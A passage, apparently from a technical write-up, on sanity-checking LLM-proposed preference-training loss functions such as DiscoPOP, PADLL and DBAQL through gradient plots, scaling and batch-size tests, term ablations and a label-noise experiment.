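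Plotting a proposed loss and its gradient shows which way the loss pushes the policy. The gradient should come from the code, through automatic differentiation, because a printed formula may contain errors. The most important point to check is the start of training, where the policy equals the reference model. A training step there should make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In the printed run, this test would have flagged proposals 5 and 10, which initially push the policy towards the rejected answers, and proposal 18, which has no gradient at all. (If the policy never moved under proposal 18, its fitness of 7.331 is roughly the score of the model before preference training.) The test would also have flagged DiscoPOP, which also pushes the wrong way at first but still trained well, so a failure is a reason to examine the loss more closely, not to reject it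 automatically.

For a drift function, the plot should show positive and negative advantages separately. Such a plot would have shown immediately that the MinAtar function has no penalty for negative advantages.

Testing the losses with very large positive and negative values of ρ can reveal overflow, and testing them with a batch of one pair can reveal another failure. DBAQL uses the variance of the batch and AQFL uses its standard deviation, and PyTorch's default versions of both return an invalid number for a single value. Both losses would therefore fail on a machine that handles one pair per processor. With larger batches, the loss for a pair can depend on which other pairs are on the same processor, so changing the hardware set-up can change the training.

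Multiplying β by 10 and dividing every ρ by 10 leaves βρ unchanged, and the loss should also stay the same, apart from a constant factor. CELL and PADLL pass this test. The five losses that Lu and colleagues had to correct all fail it, so a program could have caught these errors during the search.

**Removing one term at a time** can show which terms matter, and much of this testing also works without training. Replacing AQL's "moving quantile" with the constant 0.5 hardly changes the output, and deleting the moving quantile from DBAQL changes nothing. Only the terms that visibly affect the gradient are worth testing in repeated training runs.

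Removing a term can show that it matters, but not that the stated reason for it is right. GPT-4's stated reason for halving the weight of misranked pairs in PADLL was that they could be errors. To test this, one could train PADLL, DPO and a control that halves the weight of random pairs, first on clean labels and then with 10% and 20% of the labels flipped. If the reason is right, PADLL's lead over the other two should grow with the share of wrong labels. If the lead is just as large on clean labels, the loss may still be useful, but for some other reason.
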